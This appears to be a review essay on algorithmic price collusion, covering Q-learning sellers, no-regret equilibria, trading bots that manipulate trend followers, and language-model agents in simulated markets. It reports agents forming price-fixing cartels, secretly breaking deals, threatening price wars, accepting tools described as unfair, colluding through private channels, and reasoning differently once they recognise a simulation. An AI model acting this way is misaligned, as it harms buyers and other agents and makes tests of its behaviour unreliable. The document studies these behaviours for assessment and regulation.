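The rival cut its price in the next period, to about 1.54 if both sellers had been charging 1.78, whether the forced cut was large or small. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The rival's reaction made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and lowered the undercutting seller's discounted profits by 3 to 4% on average. After a small forced cut, both sellers went below the forced price before recovering. Calvano and colleagues argue that punishment would explain this overshoot, whereas a mechanical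 return to the resting point would not.

Other controls made punishment impossible or pointless. Sellers without memory of past prices can't respond to a price cut, and their profit gains were barely higher than the coarse price grid alone could produce. A price war does little to deter sellers that give future profits little weight. With the discount factor δ at 0.35, the profit gain was 16%, and rounding the competitive price up to the next price on the grid would already give about 12%. These controls make it harder to dismiss the high prices as an accident of the software.

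### Learning time and settings

One objection is that the sellers learn too slowly to matter. With settings in the middle of the range, they took 850,000 periods on average to finish learning, or about eight years if each period lasts five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices begin to rise long before learning ends, and that firms can train their programs in simulation, where a session takes seconds. A seller trained that way still faces the separate problem of cooperating with a rival it has never met. Language-model sellers could avoid the delay because they are already trained.

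Another objection is that the results depend on how the sellers learn. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reviews later work that found no collusion among Q-learning sellers that explored enough. It also finds little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in real pricing. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite work by Asker and colleagues on sellers that consider only immediate profit. Prices fall to the competitive level if these sellers also calculate what every other price would have earned and update all their estimates at once.

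The 10,000 combinations show that the result doesn't require a lucky choice of two numbers, but they don't resolve this objection because they all use the same learning rule and the same fading exploration. We would need data from real markets, such as German petrol stations, to find out how often firms use programs that behave this way.

### When nobody discovers that undercutting pays

Simulated sellers may keep prices high because they stopped experimenting too soon. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that this can happen to Q-learning sellers with limited exploration, for any number of firms and any finite list of prices. When experimentation ends, the sellers keep whatever prices they have reached, without having learned the value of undercutting. The paper gives conditions under which high prices persist and a minimum probability that they emerge. It also cites Abada and Lambin's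 2023 finding that the apparent collusion of Q-learning programs results from imperfect exploration, not sophistication.

Researchers call collusion "genuine" if punishment sustains it and "spurious" if the sellers have overlooked a profitable price cut. The forced price cut was supposed to distinguish the two. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the results of that test almost exactly. The rival cut its price in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006. They then switched learning off and examined what the policies would do in other situations.

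When they forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival also cut its price, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average, in 960 pairs. Epivent and Lambin had found the same earlier. It would be odd for a punishment for undercutting to fall also on a seller that had made itself easier to undercut. The cut could still be a punishment, though, since a cartel could in principle punish any departure from the agreed price.

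The return to high prices is also less informative than it looks. In 914 pairs, the sellers reach the same long-run prices from all 225 possible states, so prices would recover after any disturbance, whatever its cause. Calvano and colleagues had found that 92% of their own sessions return to the long-run prices from any starting point, and took this as a sign that the sellers reliably restart cooperation.

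The most damaging result is that, in all but one of the pairs, at least one seller could have raised its profit by deviating. The one-period price cut in the original test was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best possible sequence of prices against each frozen rival, and it raised the deviating seller's profit by 17.5% on average. The sellers kept prices high because they never tried the profitable deviations.

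This is hard to reconcile with the original study, where neither seller could improve on its policy in about half the sessions, and a seller that could usually had very little to gain. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso don't dispute those figures, but they describe the losses as one-step, whereas their own calculation lets a seller plan many steps ahead. Unlike the original study, they also restarted play from random prices every 10,000 steps when training their main group of sellers, which may explain part of the difference in results.

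A buyer who is charged 1.78 loses the same amount whether the sellers are enforcing a cartel or overlooking a way to earn more. But the reason for the high price affects how long it will last. If every pair contains a seller that could earn more, the outcome is only weakly collusive in the sense that Foxabbott and colleagues defined, and a better program could break it. Buyers still pay the high price until the firm using that program finds the opportunity.

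### Meeting a new rival

Real sellers often face rivals they didn't train with. Calvano and colleagues paired sellers from different sessions, which kept learning but no longer explored. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Even this faster recovery takes tens of thousands of periods, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out, and the firms would earn poor profits in the meantime.

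The researchers repeated the test with learning off to see how much coordination each seller would maintain with a new partner. Coordination, measured as how far prices rose from the competitive level toward the monopoly level, fell by 80%, from 0.67 of that distance to 0.13. They conclude that training produces a convention between two particular sellers that neither can use with others. The average price is a poor measure of the harm to buyers from these new pairings, because many prices were at the lowest level available to the sellers while others were scattered well above it.

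Breaking up partnerships might therefore protect buyers, at least for a while, but this depends on what the sellers can observe. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Eschenbaum and colleagues found that sellers usually return to competitive prices when paired with a new partner, but that they collude reliably in different settings if each can see only its own last price. A simpler policy is less tailored to one particular partner. An assessor who finds that collusion collapses when sellers change partners should repeat the test with simpler programs before concluding that buyers are safe.

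### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can stay high when neither seller threatens the other and neither could earn more by switching to a different program. Looking for punishment can therefore miss high prices that come from neither threats nor mistakes. Regulators still need some test of this kind, because their traditional approach depends on finding an explicit agreement, and learning programs don't make one (Quanta Magazine, *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, 2025).

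In their model, two sellers with no costs compete for one buyer, who will pay up to 1. The cheaper seller makes the sale, and if prices are equal they split it. When both sellers optimise in a single round, the price is close to 0. In the repeated version, one seller, the learner, uses a *no-regret* algorithm, which over many rounds earns almost as much on average as the best single price would have earned, given what its rival charged. A firm could reasonably want this guarantee, and it doesn't require the algorithm to punish anyone.

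Suppose the other seller ignores the learner and picks a price at random between 0 and 1 every round. If the learner charges *p*, it makes the sale with probability 1 − *p* and earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average. Its best price is 0.5, which earns it 0.25 on average. The random seller makes the sale whenever its price is below 0.5, and earns 0.125 on average. The buyer therefore pays 0.375 on average, compared with almost nothing under competition. Since the buyer always buys one unit here, the buyer's loss equals the sellers' gain.

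The random seller can do much better by choosing its odds carefully. With continuous prices, its most profitable plan is to charge more than *p* with probability 0.37/*p*, for every *p* between 0.37 (which is 1/e) and 1. The learner then earns 0.37 from any price in that range, because a higher price brings proportionally fewer sales. A tiny adjustment to the odds makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The learner then sells 37% of the time at nearly 1, and the random seller makes the other sales at lower prices, so each earns about 0.37. The buyer pays about 0.74, or 2/e, of the monopoly price. The paper's theorems guarantee only a smaller fraction, but Arunachaleswaran and colleagues got the same 0.74 from numerical calculations with up to 200 possible prices.

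If the learner uses a stricter algorithm, one with no *swap regret*, the two programs form an approximate Nash equilibrium. Swap regret measures how much more a seller could have earned by always replacing one of its prices with another, for example by charging 0.4 whenever it had charged 0.9. A seller with no swap regret could not have earned more from any such replacement. Against such a learner, the random seller has chosen the best program available to it, and the learner is also doing the best it can against a rival whose odds never change.

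The random seller avoids undercutting more often because the learner would adapt. If the random seller always charged 0.4, for instance, the learner would move just below 0.4, and the high prices would disappear. The random seller instead commits to odds that make a high price attractive to the learner, giving up some sales but earning more overall. Nobody has to threaten the learner, because charging a high price is its best choice.

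Forcing one seller to cut its price for a round reveals none of this. The random seller never reacts to anything, so it doesn't respond when an investigator forces the learner to undercut. If the random seller is forced to undercut instead, a typical learner hardly reacts, because one round barely changes its record of past results. The test finds no punishment, even though the buyer pays 74% of the monopoly price and neither firm has a reason to change its program. Together with the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, this means that the test can find what looks like punishment where undercutting would be profitable, and can also clear sellers whose high prices are stable.

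*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) argues that a regulator can still catch such sellers by auditing their regret instead of looking for threats. The audit uses calibrated regret, another name for swap regret. High prices can't persist if both sellers have almost no calibrated regret, so if prices stay high, at least one seller must fail the audit. In the example with uniformly random prices, the random seller fails. Each time it charged 0.9, the learner was charging 0.5, so the random seller would have earned far more by charging 0.49.

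The answer works, but it changes what the regulator has to prohibit. The random seller fails an audit of single rounds because it has chosen a profitable long-run strategy. The firm behind it could fairly say that it acted alone, ignored its competitor's prices and maximised its own profit. The learner passes the audit and has done nothing unusual. Both sellers benefit at the buyer's expense, but whether they have colluded depends on whether the random seller broke a rule by committing to its pricing odds.

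The equilibrium also exists when the firms choose their programs at the same time rather than one after the other, but it depends on the two programs being different. When both sellers use algorithms with no swap regret, prices fall to the competitive level, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove the same for many common no-regret algorithms in this market. An assessor who tests a pricing program only against a copy of itself could therefore find competitive prices and miss what happens when it competes with a different program.

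### When the outsider is another investor

Financial markets suit this kind of coordination because trading programs can interact millions of times in days or even hours, so learning time is much less of an obstacle than in a shop. Other investors bear the losses. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), the coalition consists of informed speculators, who know what an asset is worth before the rest of the market does.

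A speculator profits by buying when the price is below the asset's value and selling when it is above. Heavy trading moves the price towards the value, which leaves less profit for every speculator, so a cartel would tell its members to trade less. The simulated market also contains a market maker who sets the price, noise traders who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and investors who respond to the price but have no information about the value. Dou and colleagues gave the speculators Q-learning programs that could observe only recent prices and values.

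The speculators learned two ways to earn more than they would under competition. In the first, which arose when there was little noise and prices reflected the asset's value poorly, they traded cautiously until the price moved too far from its usual range. They then traded aggressively for a time, which cut everyone's profit. This threat resembles the one Calvano and colleagues reported, except that the speculators respond to the market price and can't see who moved it.

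If there was a lot of noise, or prices already reflected the value well, no such threat could work. The speculators still traded cautiously, because of a bias in how they learned. Suppose an aggressive strategy earns −20 or 40 with equal probability, for an average of 10, while a cautious one always earns 6. A few bad results can push the program's estimate for the aggressive strategy below 6. The program then stops using that strategy, so the estimate is never corrected. If a few good results push the estimate too high, the program keeps using the strategy and later results bring the estimate back down. When every speculator underestimates the aggressive strategy in this way, they all compete less and earn more.

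Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, calls collusion sustained by threats "artificial intelligence" and collusion sustained by a learning bias "artificial stupidity". He reports collusive profits at low and high levels of noise but not in between. When threats sustain the collusion, the speculators profit mainly at the expense of uninformed investors who respond to prices, whereas noise traders bear most of the loss when the learning bias sustains it. In both cases, people who never traded with the speculators are also affected, because the market becomes less liquid (harder to trade in without moving the price) and prices reflect less accurately what assets are worth.

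An assessor can work out which mechanism is responsible by changing the simulation's settings. Reducing noise strengthens collusion that depends on threats but weakens collusion that depends on the bias. Giving future profit more weight in the programs' objectives also strengthens the threats, but has little effect on the bias. These tests give better evidence than a single forced deviation because the two mechanisms should respond differently.

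Dou and colleagues think that speculators might settle on simple programs, because a better program would provoke rivals into upgrading until nobody made much profit. That seems doubtful, because the first speculator to upgrade would profit until the others caught up, so each has a reason to move first, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The speculators in the simulations all used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say this helps collusion but is not necessary for it, and they present the study as a proof of concept, not an estimate of how much investors lose.

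Goldstein is more confident that the results apply to real markets. He argues that trading programs, unlike people in an experiment, can't distinguish a laboratory from the field and so will behave the same in both. But a program can behave differently in a different market even if it can't detect the change. For example, the pricing sellers lost most of their coordination when they were matched with an unfamiliar seller, and the 2025 review of algorithmic pricing describes a study where collusion broke down when policies moved from the training environment to the market.

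### Trading against trend followers

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes more recent simulations in which informed speculators use programs that plan. The programs predict how an action now will change the market later, instead of only reacting to past results. The speculators face positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. The market also has arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited resources to correct it.

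These programs learned to manipulate the trend followers. After good news, the speculators buy heavily together and push the price above what the asset is worth. The rise attracts trend followers, who push it higher still, and the speculators sell to them before the price comes back down. Suppose an asset is worth 105 and the trend followers buy it at 112. When the price returns to 105, they lose 7 on each unit, and whoever sold to them at 112 gains it. The same strategy works in reverse after bad news.

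Dou identifies two obstacles that ordinary price-fixing doesn't face. Once a large bubble has formed, each speculator is better off abandoning the plan, for example by selling before the others do. And if no large bubble forms, the speculators have little way to punish whoever failed to help build it. A theoretical analysis shows that the coordination can be an equilibrium despite these obstacles. In the simulations, when trend following was strong, the programs learned to coordinate without communicating, by using a more complex version of the price triggers described above.

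Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) says informed AI speculators *could* do this to such investors, which is suitably cautious for a simulation. Still, the simulation shows that greater capability can create a new kind of harm, not just more of the old one. The reactive programs in the earlier study made money by holding back, which made prices less informative. The planning programs made prices more volatile and the market more fragile, which Goldstein thinks should worry regulators even more.

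The trend followers also respond to prices differently from the buyers in the pricing simulations. Those buyers purchase less when the price is high, which limits what the sellers can gain, whereas trend followers purchase more as the price rises, which makes the manipulation profitable. An assessor who models outsiders as passive would miss this strategy.

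## Repeating the test with language-model agents

Sellers that learn by trial and error, like the ones Calvano and colleagues simulated, start out knowing nothing about markets and can take hundreds of thousands of periods to settle on prices. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, some of it about price wars and how to avoid them. Sellers that run on language models can settle within about 30 periods.

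Language-model sellers can also write to one another, so they can agree on a price explicitly. Because their goal is stated in words, rewording it can change the prices they charge. An assessor therefore can't test a model once and apply the result to every product built on it.

### The first experiments

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed GPT-4 agents in the two-seller market from Calvano and colleagues' study. Lee (2026) writes in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages or being instructed to coordinate.

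*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes runs of 300 periods. In each period, the model received its goal, its costs, the last 100 periods of market history and the notes it had written to itself the period before. One version of the prompt stressed avoiding actions that undermine profitability. Another mentioned exploration, aggressive pricing and the fact that a seller can sell more by charging less than its competitor. Either could pass for ordinary business advice, but small changes in wording affected how much the agents colluded. The agents' written plans suggested that concern about price wars helped keep prices high.

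Fish and colleagues also thought a model needed to price well as a monopolist before they tested it against rivals. This is the pricing equivalent of measuring solo success. A model that can't find the best price alone may charge a strange price against rivals for reasons unrelated to them.

Lin and colleagues (2024) found a different form of coordination. Two firms, run by GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, chose how much of two products to make, and each firm could make one of them more cheaply than the other firm could. According to Lee, each withdrew from the product its rival made more cheaply. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes this as market division, reached by firms that had a persistent memory but could not message each other. Some specialisation saves money and would happen under competition too, but it harms buyers when it leaves each product with a single seller.

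Later work confirms that the set-up matters a great deal. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), some configurations brought prices close to the monopoly level and others brought them down to the competitive benchmark. In the competitive configurations, agents received summarised price histories and could see rivals' prices. This is a little surprising, since visible prices normally make it easier for a cartel to catch cheats. The agents also did well against simple programs that undercut their rivals, by posting high prices that the programs then followed upward.

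### Mixing models in one market

Most of these experiments gave every seller the same model, but real competitors may buy their pricing tools from different companies. Lee therefore ran four-seller markets with different mixes of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, each in its provider's cheapest version and with reasoning set to the minimum. Four of the eleven mixes used a single model, six gave one model to two sellers and another to the other two, and one gave each seller a different model. Each mix had 20 runs of 200 periods.

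The test used the same demand formula as Calvano and colleagues. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each agent's prompt contained an instruction to maximise long-run profit and a record of the last 20 periods, but not the demand formula or any mention of coordination. The agents could not send messages. Each seller had an incentive to undercut the others. If one cut its price to 1.50 while the rest charged 2.05, its profit would rise from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's would fall to 0.08.

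The table shows averages over the last 50 periods. As before, a profit gain of 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. The buyers' loss comes from Lee's consumer surplus figures, converted so that 100% is their loss under a monopoly.

| Sellers | Profit gain | Buyers' loss | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 119% | 19 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 79% | 19 |
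| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 111% | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 101% | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 68% | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 31% | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 85% | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 15% | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 9% | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 6% | 5 |

In 14 of the 20 runs, the four GPT sellers' prices drifted up to between 2.8 and 3.2, far above the monopoly price, and buyers lost more than they would have to a cartel. The sellers also lost, earning less than competing sellers would, so this isn't collusion in the sense of coordination that benefits its members. An assessor who looked only at profit might have concluded that the sellers were competing.

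Something similar happened in four of the all-Gemini runs, where prices froze at 3.00, the price every Gemini seller charged in the first period. At that price, by the demand formula, only about 7% of potential buyers purchase anything, and each seller earns less than half the profit it would earn under competition. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

Mixing models did not reliably protect buyers. The average profit gain was 0.31 across the mixed markets and 0.40 across the single-model ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The outcome seems to depend on which models are present. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and both mostly stopped changing their prices after about 30 periods. A market with two Gemini sellers therefore tended to settle at a higher price, and two DeepSeek sellers earned much more alongside them than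 in a market with only DeepSeek sellers. The market with one seller of each model was the best for buyers, although three of its runs still ended near the monopoly profit.

These comparisons are less certain than they appear in the table. In Lee's main test, none of the seven mixed markets differs significantly from its single-model counterparts after a correction for the seven comparisons. The effect of mixing Gemini with GPT changed sign between two batches of ten runs.

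Lee cites Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who found that in markets where firms choose quantities, pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. This counts against the earlier finding, cited in *Sticky Collusion*, that models from one family coordinate more successfully.

### The leader collects least

Within the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Gemini did the most to raise the price and gained the least of the three. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That small difference moved enough customers to put DeepSeek's profit ahead by more than a quarter of the gap between the competitive and the monopoly level. (In the market with all four models, Claude finished slightly ahead of DeepSeek, so the ranking isn't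 completely stable.)

Economists have long described this pattern among human firms. The price leader keeps prices up, and the followers charge slightly less and take its customers. Lee points out that a regulator who looks for the firm that raised its price first will find the one that profited least. Looking for the firm that profited most may instead lead the regulator to one that never raised its price.

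The leader's losses persist because it rarely retaliates. After period 30, a Gemini seller that had just been undercut lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller 18%. The threat of retaliation therefore doesn't seem to keep these prices high. A large price cut might stay profitable for a long time, much like the deviations that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found in trial-and-error sellers. But the undercuts in these runs were often small, and a large one might provoke a stronger response.

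### Adding a way to talk

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a price game in which three to eight agents have the same wholesale cost and each tries to maximise its own profit. When given a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. One agent opened by arguing that a price war would hurt everyone's margin.

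When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but competing sellers with identical costs would also end up charging identical prices. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far the price stood above cost. Anthropic does not report this or the number of games.

Agents that think alike may join a coalition together and later leave it together. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards.

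Sending messages was optional in the auction experiment in *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*. Three buyers and three sellers, all language models, submitted sealed bids and asks for eight rounds, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of its bid and ask. If a buyer bids 90 and the seller raises its ask from 50 to 70, the price rises from 70 to 80. Sellers who all agree to ask for more therefore take money from the buyers. The prompts explained how to send messages but did not suggest a use for them.

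Agents from every model tested used the channel to fix prices in some games. They set minimum asks and took turns winning the best trades. Another model, o3, read the logs and scored each game from 0 to 10 for illegality. Among 13 models from 2025, the share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. More capable models tended to have higher illegality scores, though not consistently.

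The instructions may have encouraged this by describing each agent as solely an execution algorithm and leaving risk checks to another system, which could make the legality of a trade look like someone else's responsibility. The scores measure what agents wrote, not what buyers lost, and o3 was both the judge and one of the models it judged.

Blocking messages between sellers did not end the coordination, because some sellers made deals with a buyer instead. In one game, a Claude Opus 4 seller repeatedly agreed to ask 40 while the buyer bid 64, so that they traded at 52. They could have traded at the same price by both naming 52, but the low ask and high bid presumably matched them ahead of the other traders, who then lose out. An assessor who recommends closing one channel should check which coalition is likely to form instead and who would lose from it.

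### Accepting an advantage described as unfair

Agents in an auction might not treat their messages as unfair to anyone. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents a secret tool, either a channel to one other player or strategic hints, and explicitly stated that it was unfair to the remaining players. An agent could refuse without penalty. If it accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also accepted.

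The agents played one of two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players bluff about the cards they put down, and only the next player can challenge a bluff, so two partners gain by not challenging each other. In Cleanup, agents harvest apples that stop growing unless somebody cleans the river, and they can temporarily freeze their neighbours.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, often acknowledging in their explanations that the tools were unfair. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90%. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. Refusal therefore depends more on how a tool is described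 than on the tool itself. It may not reflect a concern for fairness either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused tools openly available to every player.

Removing the instruction to maximise survival and points changed how some models behaved. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, although it still always accepted the channel. The eight models with downloadable weights behaved as before.

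An agent that accepts still needs a partner that also accepts. GPT-4.1 nearly always chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to share the hints, but Claude refused, and only 3% of these alliances took effect. One agent's refusal can therefore prevent a coalition, at least when the others can't ask someone else.

Zeng and Rudzicz also had four small models continue playing with the tools. Partners coordinated against the other players and created lasting gaps in score. The hints for Liar's Bar told partners not to challenge each other, so the results with the channel are better evidence of what agents do on their own. A model may treat an optional tool in a card game as part of the game, so the acceptance rates might not carry over to a business.

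### Cartels among vending machines

Vending-Bench, a simulation from the testing company Andon Labs, gives agents a much longer and messier job. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each agent runs a vending business for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. Its score is the money it has at the end. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there.

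Three newer models competed in the summer of 2026: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Each bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. As Reece (2026) recounts from a TechCrunch report, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, the others agreed, and it promptly cut its own price to $2.14.

A seller can make more money by undercutting a price floor that the others keep. Suppose customers want 90 bottles and always choose the cheapest. If three sellers charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and makes a profit of $19.50. If one of them charges $2.14 instead, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60. In a single round, a price floor is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and it lasts only if the sellers expect a price cut to reduce their later profits.

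Opus 5 ended with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechFeed, citing TechCrunch, reports that Opus 5 also broke the most agreements, 11 compared with 2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 for Kimi K3. It did not tell Kimi K3 for a week that it had abandoned their deal. It also began selling wholesale and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices, which is a way to control a rival's price without trusting the rival.

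### Whether training caused the cartels

If certain training produces cartels, removing it should make them rarer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes something close to this test. The previous model, Opus 4.7, had training focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out for Opus 4.8. The new model did not show the same misbehaviour in Vending-Bench, but it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals.

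The relevant passage of the system card does not mention cartels, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still fixed prices, though less often than earlier Claude models. In one run it accepted a proposal, raised its prices for core drinks by about 34%, and noted that the collusion had held perfectly. It also frequently threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price. Andon Labs no longer found the deception or the attempts to gain power over competitors.

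Price fixing may have survived because agents need no special training to do it. Joining a cartel doesn't require lying, and the instruction to make as much money as possible already gives an agent a reason to join.

Even the decline in price fixing is hard to attribute to the missing training. Anthropic may have changed other things between the two models, and the training it removed covered both business skills and defences against hostile agents. Opus 4.8 was also worse at the job in general, accepting supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. It might have formed fewer cartels simply because it negotiated badly. A proper test would train two copies of a model identically except for the business training and count the cartels each one joined.

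Cartels reappeared with the next model Andon Labs tested, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 formed them in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails that were about coordination was also more than twice as high.

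In five Arena runs with three competing models, only Fable 5 proposed price fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, while GPT-5.5 never accepted them. Fable 5 finished last, which resembles Lee's result that the leader collects least. However, Fable 5 also did worse than Opus 4.7 in the version without competitors, so weaker business skills could explain its last place.

### Comparing messages with actions

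The $2.15 price floor would look like a successful cartel to anyone who read only the emails. In a subtler example from Lee's markets, DeepSeek sellers mentioned collusion in 34% of their notes, more than any other model, yet the all-DeepSeek markets had a profit gain of only 0.24. Half of the all-DeepSeek runs settled near the competitive price, and even in those runs the agents described the result as tacit collusion.

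*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion separately in agents' actions and in their messages. The agents work as a team to assign software tasks, schedule meetings or transfer patients between hospitals. Each agent earns a reward for its choices, and the team's goal is to maximize the total.

The first measure is the team's regret, which is how far its total score falls below the best it could have achieved. If the best assignment of tasks scores 40 and the team scores 34, its regret is 6. Regret shows that the team underperformed but not who benefited.

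To measure a coalition's advantage, Nakamura and colleagues calculate how much more each agent could have earned by changing only its own choice, then subtract the coalition members' average from the other agents' average. Suppose two of four agents form a coalition and could have earned 0 and 1 more, an average of 0.5. The other two could have earned 2 and 3 more, an average of 2.5. The coalition's advantage is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. A positive number means that, on average, the members came closer than the others to the most they could have earned given what the other agents chose.

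The calculation can miss a loss when the coalition leaves the others no better option. Suppose four agents choose among two tasks worth 10 and two worth 5, and a second agent on the same task earns nothing. If two agents secretly agree to take the tasks worth 10, the team can still earn the maximum of 30, so it has no regret. The other two have no regret either, because they would earn nothing by switching to a task that is already taken. The measured advantage is zero, although the coalition's members each earn twice as much as the others. An assessor should also compare each agent's reward with what it earns when no coalition can form.

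Nakamura and colleagues tested whether ordinary agents would collude by giving two members of a team a secret channel without telling them to misuse it. The coalition's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models. This count alone is weak evidence, because if the channel had no effect and the advantage were equally likely to rise or fall in each model, it would rise in 11 or more about a third of the time. When the prompt told the pair to maximise their joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

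A language model also scored the conversations from 0 to 5, but with ordinary prompts the scores rose by a point or more for only two of the 19 models tested. Most of the apparent gains therefore came without incriminating messages. Models with higher scores did not tend to have larger advantages in either condition.

Nakamura and colleagues also found "collusion on paper", where agents plan in their messages to collude but then choose actions that aren't collusive. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of resources usually achieved their aims, while those made up of department agents often failed because they lacked the means. When colluders claimed authority over their teammates or traded favours with them, they sometimes all went for the same attractive task and did worse than without any persuasion.

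Another problem with using the secret channel as a test is that it gives two agents more room to communicate as well as privacy. A pair that can discuss its plans may do better without intending to disadvantage anyone. Giving the same pair an extra channel that everyone can read would help separate the effect of privacy from the effect of extra communication.

### From simulated shops to real ones

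Agents sometimes recognise that they are in a simulation, which can make them more or less likely to collude. Andon Labs found Opus 4.8 reasoning that the simulation allowed price coordination, but on another occasion the model declined to collude because it thought doing so was risky and probably against the rules. Fable 5 described price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered it later in the same run, calling it market stabilisation. An agent may collude more than it would in a real shop if it thinks no real customer will pay, or less if it expects a penalty.

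TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) rightly cautions that the Arena result doesn't prove what Opus 5 would do in a live business. But we can't dismiss a model's behaviour in a simulation just because it recognises the simulation. According to TechFeed, Petersson of Andon Labs argues that nobody has shown that models can tell a benchmark from real operations as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life.

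The simulated markets also differ from real ones in ways that affect the incentive to collude. Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so a price cut wins far more sales than it would among loyal customers, which should make cartels harder to sustain. But most of these agents were told only to maximise profit, and had no manager to question a sudden price rise. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) adds that real firms use different models, private prompts and different information, and update their systems at different times. Lee's market with one seller of each model suggests that such variety can help buyers, but it could disappear if many firms adopted the same pricing tool.

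The agents are still far from skilled at running a shop. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the single-player version, several times what the leading models made. Better agents might hold a cartel together more reliably, or they might notice sooner that undercutting is profitable.

Rankings of models will soon be out of date because providers replace their models every few months. The tendency to coordinate is better supported, since it has appeared in price games, auctions and year-long simulations, with models from several companies, ranging from GPT-4 to those of 2026. A firm that is told to expect competitive prices from its pricing agent should ask for a test that uses the agent's exact prompt and memory, includes other companies' models as competitors, and starts from several different prices. The test should record what buyers pay, because the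 agents' messages and profits don't reliably show it.

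## Looking for the effect in markets that already use algorithms

Petrol stations, online shops and landlords already use software to set prices, so it should be possible to check whether their customers pay more as a result. But unlike in a simulation, where the researcher assigns the algorithms, real sellers decide for themselves whether to use one and seldom tell anyone. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, give this secrecy as a key reason why field evidence was so slow to appear.

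Sellers that adopt pricing software also differ from those that don't. Suppose city petrol stations earn 7 cents a litre, rural ones earn 9, and software adds 1 cent wherever a station installs it. If only the city stations install it, adopters earn 8 cents and the others earn 9, so the software seems to lower margins. Following the same stations over time removes that error. But a station may install software because a new manager has arrived, and the manager might have raised margins anyway.

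Even a reliable estimate of the effect on prices wouldn't show that sellers had stopped competing. The software might just predict demand better, which would help even a seller with no rivals. Researchers therefore look for effects that appear only when competitors use software too.

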